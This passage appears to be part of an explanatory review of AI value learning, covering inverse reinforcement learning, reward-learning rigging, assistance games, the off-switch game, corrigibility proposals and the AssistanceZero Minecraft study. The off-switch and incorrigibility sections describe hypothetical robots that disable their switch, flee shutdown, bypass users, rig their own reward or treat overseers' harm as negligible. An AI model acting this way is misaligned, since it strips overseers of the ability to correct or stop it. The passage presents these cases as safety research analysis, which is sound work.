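All three explanations predict that she buys the cigarettes, but they imply that the robot should act very differently. It should fetch them for her if she likes smoking and throw them away if she dislikes it, and it has no reason to do either if she is indifferent. Most people would prefer a fourth explanation, that she cares about her health but gives in to a craving, yet this fits her behaviour no better than the other three.

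Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier result to show how much regret this ignorance could cause. Regret is the amount by which a policy's return falls short of the best possible return. For any policy the robot adopts, at least one reward function that fits the behaviour gives that policy at least half the maximum possible regret.

### Why watching for longer doesn't help

Watching her in more situations, such as when the price doubles or her daughter visits, would not tell the robot what she wants. Suppose she doesn't buy cigarettes in front of her daughter. The robot could conclude that she is rational and gets a reward of 1 for not buying when her daughter is there, or that she is anti-rational and gets −1 for it. Both explanations fit what she did. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

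This differs from the older problem that too many reward functions fit optimal behaviour, which observation can help a great deal to solve. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) let a system add a known reward to any situation and watch how the person responds. Suppose the owner's reward for being in a noisy kitchen is between −1 and 1, and she can stay there or go to a neutral room worth 0. If she leaves when the system adds nothing, her reward for the kitchen is below 0. If she then stays when the system adds 0.5, it is above −0.5. Each demonstration halves the range, so ten narrow it to about 0.002.

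But this works only because the owner always takes the better option. If she always took the worse one, each step would discard the half of the range that contained the answer, and the estimate would finish at the wrong end of the scale.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of the woman's behaviour has to reproduce her whole policy, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the policy alone. The programs for the explanations in the table are barely longer than that. To get the rational smoker, a programmer takes the program for her policy and adds two lines, one that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and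 one that picks the action with the highest reward.

A realistic explanation has to specify much more, including how strong the craving is, how stress affects it and how far ahead she thinks. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects a person's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of somebody's planner would have to include the size of every such effect. A preference for short programs therefore favours the silly explanations.

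It also can't distinguish the right explanation from its opposite. For any planner p, we can define a reversed planner −p that treats every reward as its negative. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. The reversed explanation is barely longer than the original, but a robot that adopted it would work against everything the woman wants.

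Part of this argument is informal. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore have to assume a reasonable language, and even then they only conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex than the silly ones. The point about opposites is better supported, since it only requires that the language can express a minus sign briefly.

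### What a normative assumption adds

To choose between the explanations, an IRL method needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what people want, or how they fall short of it, that observation alone can't supply. For example, a designer might assume that what people say about their lives in calm moments counts for more than what they buy during a craving. Then, if the woman tells a friend she wishes she could quit, her remark is evidence that buying cigarettes is a mistake. Without the assumption, the remark is just another action, which can be explained by supposing that she is rational and gets a reward for saying it.

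People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. But the agreement is only partial. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and the order of questions can change how someone describes their own values. Designers would still have to decide whose assumptions to build in.

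Another kind of evidence comes from how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her cards are so strong that only one unlikely hand could beat them, but Bob is betting as if he has it. Alice stays in. She may want to win money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be judging her chances by his confidence. Her action is the same either way, but if Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. We'd still have to assume that a variable labelled as Alice's chance of winning represents that. Nobody can yet read a human brain in this way.

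*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) questions the assumption, made in nearly all IRL research, that a single scale can rank everything a person cares about. Drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri argues that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no reward function could represent them completely. If so, a correct planner wouldn't be enough, because there would be no correct reward function to find. This claim is much more controversial than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which assumes that the reward function exists.

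### Goals that look the same in one kitchen

Most IRL research avoids the planner problem by choosing a behavioural model in advance. Skalse and Abate analysed this approach for perfect optimality, noisy rationality and maximum causal entropy. They found that even if the model is exactly right and the data are unlimited, it is impossible to tell some reward functions apart by observing behaviour.

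Assuming perfect optimality leaves the most uncertainty about the owner's goals, because optimal behaviour shows only which actions are best. If she always puts her glasses in the cabinet, the method learns that she prefers the cabinet, but not whether she prefers the counter to the floor. Under the two noisy models, worse mistakes are generally rarer, so behaviour also shows how the inferior options compare, although two kinds of ambiguity remain.

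One comes from adding a bonus that later cancels out, which researchers call potential shaping. Give every state s any number Φ(s), and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot might get a bonus for picking up a plate and lose it on putting the plate down. Over a whole run, these bonuses and losses cancel, leaving only −Φ for the starting state. This term is the same for every policy, so adding the bonuses never changes which policy is better.

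The other ambiguity arises when an action's outcome depends on chance. Suppose a wet plate that the owner puts on the rack stays there 90% of the time and breaks 10% of the time. One reward function gives 1 for a plate that stays and −5 for a plate that breaks, which averages 0.4. Another rewards breakage, giving 0 for a plate that stays and 4 for a plate that breaks, which also averages 0.4. Leaving the plate in the sink gives 0 under both, so both predict the same behaviour, which is that the owner will use the rack.

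This does no harm in the owner's kitchen. Skalse and Abate prove that under either noisy model, all the reward functions that fit the behaviour rank every policy in the same order, as long as the robot works in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations. But if the robot moves to a kitchen with a worse rack, where half the plates break, using the rack is worth −2 under the sensible reward function and 2 under the other. A robot with the sensible function would leave the plates in the sink, while a robot with the other would keep putting them in the rack and breaking half of them.

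This weakens one of the main reasons for using IRL, that a reward function carries over to new settings. Skalse and Abate show that if the probabilities of different outcomes change at all, or if the discount factor does, the inferred reward function can in the worst case be as far from the true one as their measure of distance allows. An actual method might do much better, because it could use observations of the owner in several kitchens or start with a bias against rewarding breakages, though the developer would have to supply that bias.

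### Which mistakes in the model matter

No behavioural model describes people exactly, so it matters which errors an IRL method can tolerate. Getting β wrong is harmless because it scales all the inferred values by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. If the owner who washes 73 pans in 100 by hand really has a β of 2, the true difference in value is 0.5 rather than the inferred 1, and all her other values are halved too.

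Noisy rationality also tolerates much larger errors if the robot only needs to find the best policy. Skalse and Abate prove that it gives the right answer for anyone who sometimes takes every action but takes the best one most often. The exact percentages don't have to follow the formula, because they contain more information than the robot needs to identify the best action. Perfect optimality, by contrast, tolerates no error. If the owner uses the dishwasher for one pan in ten by mistake, a robot that assumes optimality has to conclude that the dishwasher is as good as washing by hand, while one that assumes noisy rationality can treat it as the worse option. Maximum causal entropy tolerates more error than perfect optimality but less than noisy rationality.

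Noisy rationality allows for mistakes, but it assumes that the action a person takes most often is the best one. If the smoker would be better off without cigarettes, that assumption is false for her, and no choice of β will correct the inference.

Small errors about the discount factor, or about how the world responds to actions, can also make the inferred reward badly wrong. In 2024 Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct results, contrary to what they had presumed in 2023. A bonus that cancels under a discount factor of γ₁ leaves an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) under a discount factor of γ₂. If the two factors are 0.99 and 0.98 and Φ is 1,000 in some state, the robot gets an extra 10 for reaching that state, which outweighs the 1 it gets for a clean plate. Narrowing the gap between the factors doesn't limit the error, because Φ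 can be any size.

This result is worrying because people don't seem to have one fixed discount factor. Psychologists find that people's impatience fits a different curve, called hyperbolic discounting. But the result describes the worst case, and an actual method may never infer a reward function with such large hidden bonuses. Skalse and Abate cite an experimental study by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that wrong behavioural models can lead to large errors in practice, but the errors shrink as the models improve.

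### An agent that chooses whom to ask

If the robot acts while it is still learning the reward function, instead of only watching, its actions can affect what it learns. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a mild version that may already happen, in which a system shows people manipulative adverts and then infers from their purchases that they really like the products.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Becoming a banker is easy and brings a reward of 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, while becoming a doctor is hard and brings only 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". A child who maximises expected reward will therefore ask the mother,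 and so choose the goal while appearing to learn it.

The child will even give up reward to do this. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1, whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Yet asking the mother is worse by the standards of either a banker or a doctor.

An agent may also avoid learning its reward function. The researchers built a small grid in which an agent could ask either parent which career to pursue, collect money as a banker or collect a stethoscope as a doctor. Each step reduced its reward by 0.1. In one version, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but its reward function remained an even mixture of the two careers until it asked. It went straight to the money without asking and scored 4.9 under that mixture. It scored only −0.1 under the reward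 function it would have learned from asking, where it could have scored 0.9.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can shift, on average, the reward function it will end up with. A process is uninfluenceable if the agent only uncovers facts that were true all along, as when the parents always agree and the child finds out what they think. To prevent rigging, they propose defining the goal by what would have happened without the agent. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward we write in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. It gains nothing by tampering with the envelope if we instead tell it to maximise the reward we would have written had we never switched it on.

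Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking a parent, and they lose some of their ability to correct the goal later. Assistance games are a different approach, in which the AI accounts for its uncertainty about what the person wants when it chooses actions.

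### When a rough answer is enough

IRL can still be useful. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that it performs well on many well-specified problems, and Skalse and Abate allow that a behavioural model might be free of error in a narrow domain. Researchers have used IRL to teach helicopters aerobatics. The normative assumption needed there, that an expert pilot is trying to fly well and mostly succeeds, is almost certainly true. Anyone watching can also see whether the helicopter has learned the manoeuvre.

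Amin and colleagues show how a system might handle many tasks in one domain. They consider a car that gets a known reward for parking but has to learn from its owner not to box in other cars. The owner gives a demonstration only when the car does clearly worse than the owner would have. If d numbers describe the owner's preferences and ε is the largest loss the owner will ignore, the number of such mistakes grows no faster than d² log(d/ε), however many tasks the car faces. This is encouraging when d is small, but multiplying d by ten raises the limit more than a hundredfold. The result also assumes that the owner notices every serious mistake and always demonstrates the best policy.

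So the reply works best where people are competent, their goals are few and someone can check the result. Spizzirri draws a similar distinction. A fixed account of human values is often adequate for tools with a bounded task and outside monitoring, but autonomous systems change the world that the account described. A robot that arranges the smoker's shopping, diet and medical appointments meets few of these conditions, even though each decision is small.

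Language models aren't limited to a narrow domain either, since people ask them about almost anything. Developers often train them on people's choices between two answers, and Spizzirri argues that these choices are as ambiguous as any other behaviour. The same recorded choice could come from a deep ethical commitment, a passing whim, a misunderstanding of the answers, or an attempt to influence what the model does in future.

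## Assistance games: a robot that lets itself be switched off

Behaviour alone doesn't reveal what a person wants, so a robot that infers a reward function may settle on the wrong one and pursue it as firmly as the right one. An assistance game models a robot that stays uncertain about the reward function. A human and a robot act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the human knows what it is, so the robot has to learn what the human wants while helping.

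Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this model as a formal definition of the problem of aligning a robot's values with people's. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes two assumptions of ordinary IRL that the model drops: that the robot only watches, and that the person acts as if nobody were learning from them. In an assistance game, the robot can ask a question, or try something small and see how its owner reacts. The owner can also teach. She might put one plate in the right cabinet, even though leaving it on the counter would be quicker, so that the robot learns where the other plates go. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the way a person would act when working alone may not be best for the pair.

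Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, give a definition that, with simpler symbols, has both players maximise

J = E[ R(s₁, h₁, r₁; θ) + γ R(s₂, h₂, r₂; θ) + … ]

where h and r are the actions of the human and the robot at each step, and θ stands for everything about the human's goal that the robot can't observe. At the start, chance picks θ from a prior, a probability distribution over the goals the human might have. The human's policy can depend on θ. The robot's policy can depend only on what has happened so far.

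Stuart Russell, who worked on both the early IRL paper and this model, sees it as a way to keep control of very capable machines. He points out that a robot with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to stop people switching it off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. People can't write down everything they care about, so the fixed goal will probably be wrong somewhere, and they'll need the switch when it is. Russell therefore wants the robot to serve the human's preferences while allowing for the possibility that it may be mistaken about them. Laidlaw and colleagues recount that in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argued that a method for keeping even superintelligent AI under control could be built around assistance games.

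### Why an uncertain robot waits

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces Russell's argument to a single decision. A robot considering an action can take it at once and bypass its owner, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the owner either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the household robot finds some jars of cloudy liquid at the back of the fridge and considers throwing them out. There is a 60% chance that they are rubbish, in which case clearing them is worth 10 to the owner. There is a 40% chance that they are vegetables she is fermenting, in which case throwing them out is worth −8. If the robot is off, the jars stay where they are, which is worth 0. The robot's options then have these expected values:

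- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−8) = 2.8
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for an owner who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting keeps the possible gain and removes the possible loss, so the robot prefers to leave its switch working even though it expects the action to be good. The difference of 3.2 is the expected loss that waiting avoids, 0.4 × 8.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The same reasoning shows that free information can't hurt someone who uses it sensibly.

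The result holds only if the robot treats a press of the switch as evidence that the action is a bad idea. If it thought that presses came at random and stopped it half the time, waiting would be worth only 1.4.

### How much human error the robot can tolerate

Real owners make mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability q, whether the jars are rubbish or not. Waiting is then worth

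0.6 × 10 × (1 − q) − 0.4 × 8 × q = 6 − 9.2q

This falls below 2.8 when q is more than about 0.35, so the robot still defers to an owner who is wrong one time in five, but not to one who is wrong two times in five.

Sometimes a robot should ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch, since the car has little uncertainty about its task and the child is unlikely to notice a real problem. But a system far more capable than its adult owner might ignore her for the same reasons, and the mathematics alone doesn't prevent this.

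A fixed error rate is crude, because people are usually more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also consider a noisily rational human, who makes costly mistakes less often. They assume that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and show that

incentive to wait = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S measures how strongly the human's chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and C is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with her ability to tell good actions from bad. If she can't tell them apart, S is zero and the robot has no reason to wait.

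A year later, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out what the robot does for any belief and any pattern of human error. This generality matters because bell-curve beliefs and noisy rationality are typically unrealistic, according to the paper. The robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

A very uncertain robot is useless, even though the formula might suggest making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Exaggerating the uncertainty gave it more reason to wait but made it worse at picking a good action to propose, and the loss in value was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that asking has no downside. If interrupting the owner about the jars reduces the value to her by more than 3.2, the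 robot should go ahead without her.

### Less to learn, less reason to wait

The robot's uncertainty shrinks as it gets to know its owner. The same calculation for the jars shows what this does to the switch:

| Robot's confidence that the jars are rubbish | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect owner | Highest error rate at which waiting still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6 | 35% |
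| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain what its owner wants will wait for her decision only if she never makes mistakes. If its certainty is justified, she loses nothing when it ignores her. But people want an off switch for when a robot is confident and wrong, and that is when it has no reason to let them use it.

The robot may also be able to learn from sources other than the human's decision, which is the only new information in the basic game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself. Suppose it could identify the jars by reading the owner's old messages. It would then get the full 6, while waiting for an owner who is wrong 10% of the time is worth 5.08. If the owner might switch it off before it finished reading,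 it would have a reason to disable the switch first.

Even a robot that knows exactly what its owner values may lack facts that she has. It may know how much she likes fermented vegetables but not that this batch has gone mouldy. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) accounts for this in his definition of a settled goal. An agent's goal is settled when the agent sees human intervention neither as evidence about the goal nor as a way to correct its own errors. He argues that such an agent sees the human veto only as a risk to manage, even if its goal is benevolent.

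An agent that cares about human welfare can't reach its goal by killing everyone, but it can make people less likely to use their veto, for instance by influencing them or making itself indispensable. Clark points out that the few people who hold the veto count for little in a goal that adds up everyone's welfare. If 800 people oversee a system that serves 8 billion, they make up one ten-millionth of that population, so even serious harm to all 800 would barely reduce total welfare. This calculation assumes that only the overseers are harmed and that the agent expects no benefit from oversight. Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how common settled goals are, and that an agent with well-calibrated uncertainty would prefer to defer to a rational human. He is therefore warning about what might follow if an assistance-game robot stopped being uncertain.

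### When the truth is missing from the prior

A robot can also be uncertain among goals that don't include the true one. It updates its beliefs by multiplying the prior probability of each possible goal by how well that goal explains what it has seen. If the prior gives the true goal a probability of zero, that probability stays at zero whatever the owner does.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can have the same effect. In kitchen terms, suppose a robot can clean the worktop with soap, which is worth 1, or with a strong chemical. The chemical is worth 2 if the worktop can withstand it and −50 if it can't, and the two cases are equally likely. The owner knows which kind of worktop she has, but the robot doesn't. One robot in ten has a reversed sign in its reward function, so it counts a ruined worktop as worth 54 instead of −50.

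The faulty robot is uncertain about the worktop, as it should be according to the theory. But it rates the chemical above soap in both cases (2 and 54, against 1), so nothing the owner says can change its choice. The 5% of cases in which the worktop is ruined contribute −2.5 to the average. Even if every other case scored the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6, so the owner would be better off without the robot.

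An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because being off is worth 0 and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on. Carey compares this with a robot hard-coded to shut down on command. The owner can tell it to use soap and then order a shutdown if it reaches for the chemical. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

Hard-coding obedience to a shutdown command only works while the robot can't avoid the command. A faulty robot will go where its owner can't reach it if it can finish the job there. Carey tries rewarding the robot for accepting a shutdown. When the reward is large, even a working robot switches off and gets nothing done. When the reward equals what the robot expects to get by carrying on, the robot avoids the command if doing so brings even a slight gain, and accepts the shutdown if avoiding it brings a slight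 loss.

The off-switch theorem doesn't apply to the faulty robot, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey objects that people need an off switch precisely when the designers have got something else wrong. He would prefer safety to depend on one small, carefully checked module rather than on a complete account of what people might want.

More fundamentally, the human may not have a reward function for the robot's prior to include. Assistance games assume that one exists, and Spizzirri objects that being uncertain about which function it is differs from being uncertain about whether there is one at all. If human values don't fit on a single scale, every goal in the robot's prior is wrong to some extent.

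### When the human and the robot see different things

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that a robot with correct beliefs may act without giving even a perfectly rational human the chance to switch it off.

Their example is an AI assistant that helps a user delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

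| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the code is worth −1 to her on average, and a user with version 2.0 should agree, because it is worth 2. The average payoff over the four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best they can do.

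The assistant's silence and its questions now both give the user information. When it asks, she can work out that it has modern code, so she knows to refuse on version 1.0. If it asked every time, she would learn nothing from the question.

Giving the human more information might seem to solve the problem, and it does if she knows everything the assistant knows. Short of that, it can make the assistant ask less. Garber and colleagues describe a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0 and two kinds of code, A and B:

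| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the robot's best policy is always to ask, and she agrees only on version 2.0, for an average value of 6/6 = 1. If she sees the whole number, always asking has an average value of 7/6, because she can now also agree on version 1.1. But running code A at once and asking only about code B raises the average to 8/6. Seeing the whole number makes her very good at judging code B, and she and the robot can use this best if she knows that every question is about code B.

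Communication has similar effects. An assistant that can pass on everything it has seen never needs to bypass the user. But if it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more can take it from always asking to almost never asking. Garber and colleagues also consider a user who doesn't think about what a question implies. Extra information can make the outcome worse for such a user, so an assistant that wants to help her could have a reason to withhold it.

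In these examples the assistant bypasses the user for her own good, and she benefits on average. But she can no longer treat being bypassed as a sign that something is wrong, because a faulty assistant like Carey's and a correct one like Garber's might both run code without asking.

### Rewarding deference directly

In an assistance game, deference is a by-product of the robot's uncertainty about the task. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes rewarding it directly. "Corrigible" describes a system that lets people correct it or shut it down. His agent has five separate scores, in descending order of importance:

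1. Deference: it waits for human approval.
2. Switch access: it keeps the off switch working.
3. Truthfulness: it makes no false statements.
4. Low impact: it avoids steps that close off future options.
5. The task itself.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the scores, with weights far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for a failure of deference. Suppose the task score ranges from −10 to 10 and has a weight of 1, while deference scores 1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, with a weight of 80. Acting without approval then lowers the total by 160 compared with waiting, and doing better at the task can raise it by at most 20. The robot that is certain about the jars will now wait for an owner who often makes mistakes, because waiting no longer has to improve its task score.

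Nayebi proves that in a single round, such an agent always waits, whatever each side can see. In the file-deletion game, always asking was worth only 1, while the best policy was worth 1.75. But Nayebi's agent can also send messages. If it truthfully reports which code it has, the user can run the code only when it works, which is worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

He extends the guarantee to several rounds, to agents that create other agents, and to scores that a system has learned only approximately. This result is narrower than it seems, because it requires the safety margins to exceed anything the agent could gain in later rounds. Under the paper's definitions, this is possible only if the discount factor is below 1/9, meaning that a reward one round away counts for less than a ninth of a reward now. That rules out a robot that plans a long task.

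The proposal also depends on measuring the scores correctly, which Nayebi regards as an ordinary machine-learning problem of collecting good data. But a grader for truthfulness or low impact, like any other grader, can make mistakes that a system learns to exploit. The outcome also depends on how well people supervise the obedient agent. Nayebi shows that corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good outcome for people, and his proof that his agent is beneficial assumes a vigilant human who refuses every action that looks harmful given what she knows.

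*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as part of the assistance game. Each option pairs an ordinary action with a 0 or 1 for whether to shut down, and the human's message to the robot includes whether she wants it off. The paper proposes that preferences about shutdown and about tasks should not depend on each other. The "non-Archimedean" utilities of its title are scales on which no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another. Nayebi's weights achieve something similar with ordinary numbers, but only because he limits how much the task can be worth.

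### What can now be computed

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny examples. The robot has to plan for what it might come to believe as well as what might happen, so the number of possibilities grows quickly. The 2018 paper on the Bellman update reduced the computation required by an exponential factor, but it was still too slow for a robot to do while working.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for assistance games that repeat many times. In each round, the human has a preference and takes an action, and the assistant sees only that action before it responds. The two have to develop a shared language as they play. With ten preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ possible pairs of policies.

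In the long run, their methods earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about the limits of computation is false. Halving the average shortfall from that 63% takes roughly four times as many rounds if the human and the assistant agree on a code in advance, and roughly 16 times as many if they don't.

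The guarantee describes the worst case, so an assistant might do much better in a particular kitchen. But it holds only if the human also follows a prescribed algorithm and nothing the assistant does can change her future preferences. It therefore doesn't cover an assistant that makes its job easier by changing what people want.

Some assistance games can be solved exactly and quickly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies games where the human can reveal her goal with one action, without any loss to herself. In its example, a person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one more. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

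Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot starts out 80% sure that she wants the tall one. She puts her block at the side. A robot that uses ordinary IRL assumes that she is acting as if she were alone. Someone who wanted the wide shape would certainly have done this, and someone who wanted the tall shape would have done it half the time, so the robot's belief in the wide shape rises to

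(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, and puts its block on top. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have put its block at the side, so she gets the tall shape either way.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that the person is thinking about how a robot will interpret her actions. If she wanted the tall shape, she would have put her block on top, since that leaves no doubt. When she puts it at the side, the robot infers that she wants the wide shape and completes it. The calculation takes about as long as planning with the goal already known.

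Earlier researchers doubted this kind of reasoning because the robot may misunderstand people who aren't trying to send a signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the reasoning at least makes the robot more responsive to what people do. "Corrigible" in their title means that a person can steer the robot to any of the goals it considers possible. Their robot has no off switch, and a person still couldn't steer it to a third shape that it had never considered.

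### Help with building a house

The largest test so far took place in *Minecraft*, a video game about building with blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues gave a person the plan of a house and had an AI assistant help build it without seeing the plan. Earlier experiments had used fewer than 20 possible goals, and this one had more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Both players gained a point whenever either of them placed or removed a block correctly, and lost a point whenever either did so incorrectly.

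Standard RL failed when tested with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that adjusts a policy directly according to the rewards it gets. Most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The reward was a very noisy signal because it also depended on what the person did, and because even a sensible guess about a hidden plan is often wrong.

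The researchers got slightly better results by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but they warn that this could be dangerous. The two players no longer share a reward, so the assistant could gain by stopping the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero can simulate a move because it has the rules of the game and a way to tell who is winning, but an assistant isn't told the goal or what the person will do next. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to output an action, an estimate of future reward, the probability of each type of block at every location in the finished house, and a forecast of the person's next action. The search uses these forecasts to simulate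 what would happen after each possible action. Training then adjusts the network towards the actions selected by the search.

Training took far more practice than real people could provide, so the assistant practised with simulated people. To create these models, the team recorded five people over 18 building sessions. Models that only maximised reward, including one based on noisy rationality, built much faster than the real people and predicted their actions poorly. Assistants trained with these models performed worst. Models made by behavioural cloning predicted people's actions well but built too slowly. The best models combined cloning with some planning.

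The researchers tested the assistants on houses that hadn't appeared in training. They compared the RL methods using a simulated person based on cloning, and then compared AssistanceZero with an imitation-trained assistant using one that combined cloning and planning:

| Simulated person | Assistant | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | None | 200 | – |
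| Cloning | PPO | 203 | 0% |
| Cloning | PPO, best version | 191 | 7% |
| Cloning | AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% |
| Cloning and planning | None | 245 | – |
| Cloning and planning | Imitation-trained | 241 | 3% |
| Cloning and planning | AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers turned off its search after training, so its advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during use. The imitation-trained assistant first learned to predict builders' actions from 10,000 simulated sessions, then learned to copy a human expert who had helped in nine of the recorded sessions. Nine sessions is very little, so an assistant with more examples might have done better. The team didn't test the full method that developers use for chatbots, which adds RL on human judgements, because it is hard to judge whether a single action, such as a step to the left, is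 helpful.

Sixteen people then built houses with the assistants. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

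This is good evidence that assistance games can produce useful helpers at a scale that many researchers had thought impractical. It also shows a mild form of correction, since the assistant treated a removed block as information about the goal. But the experiment had no off switch, and the assistant had no private information it could have used to bypass the person. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the experiment didn't test Carey's problem of a goal that the designers hadn't allowed for. The off-switch theorem is about an ideal agent that maximises the shared reward, whereas AssistanceZero is a network trained with RL. Like the agent that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin, it could have learned something other than the goal its designers gave it.

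Laidlaw and colleagues would like to train language models in the same way. The actions would be chat messages, and the hidden goal would be a description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description at the end and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear, and less reason to deceive the user, because fooling the user wouldn't fool the judge. But the assistant could still gain by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

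## Behavioural cloning: small mistakes that lead to larger ones

Behavioural cloning trains a system on recordings of people to do what a person would do. Developers can fall back on it when they can't write down what people want and don't trust a system to infer it. A perfect copy of a careful driver would drive carefully and have no reward function to exploit. But every real copy makes some mistakes, and each mistake changes the situation in which it makes its next prediction.

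### A van that had only seen good driving

In the late 1980s, a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University steered a van along roads. Dean Pomerleau, who described the system in *ALVINN*, trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the correct steering direction. The network became unreliable on curves sharper than those in the pictures.

In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau switched to a human teacher. While a person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour, the network received the camera image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, and learned to predict the person's steering. After about five minutes it could steer by itself at up to 20 miles per hour, even on parts of the road not included in its training.

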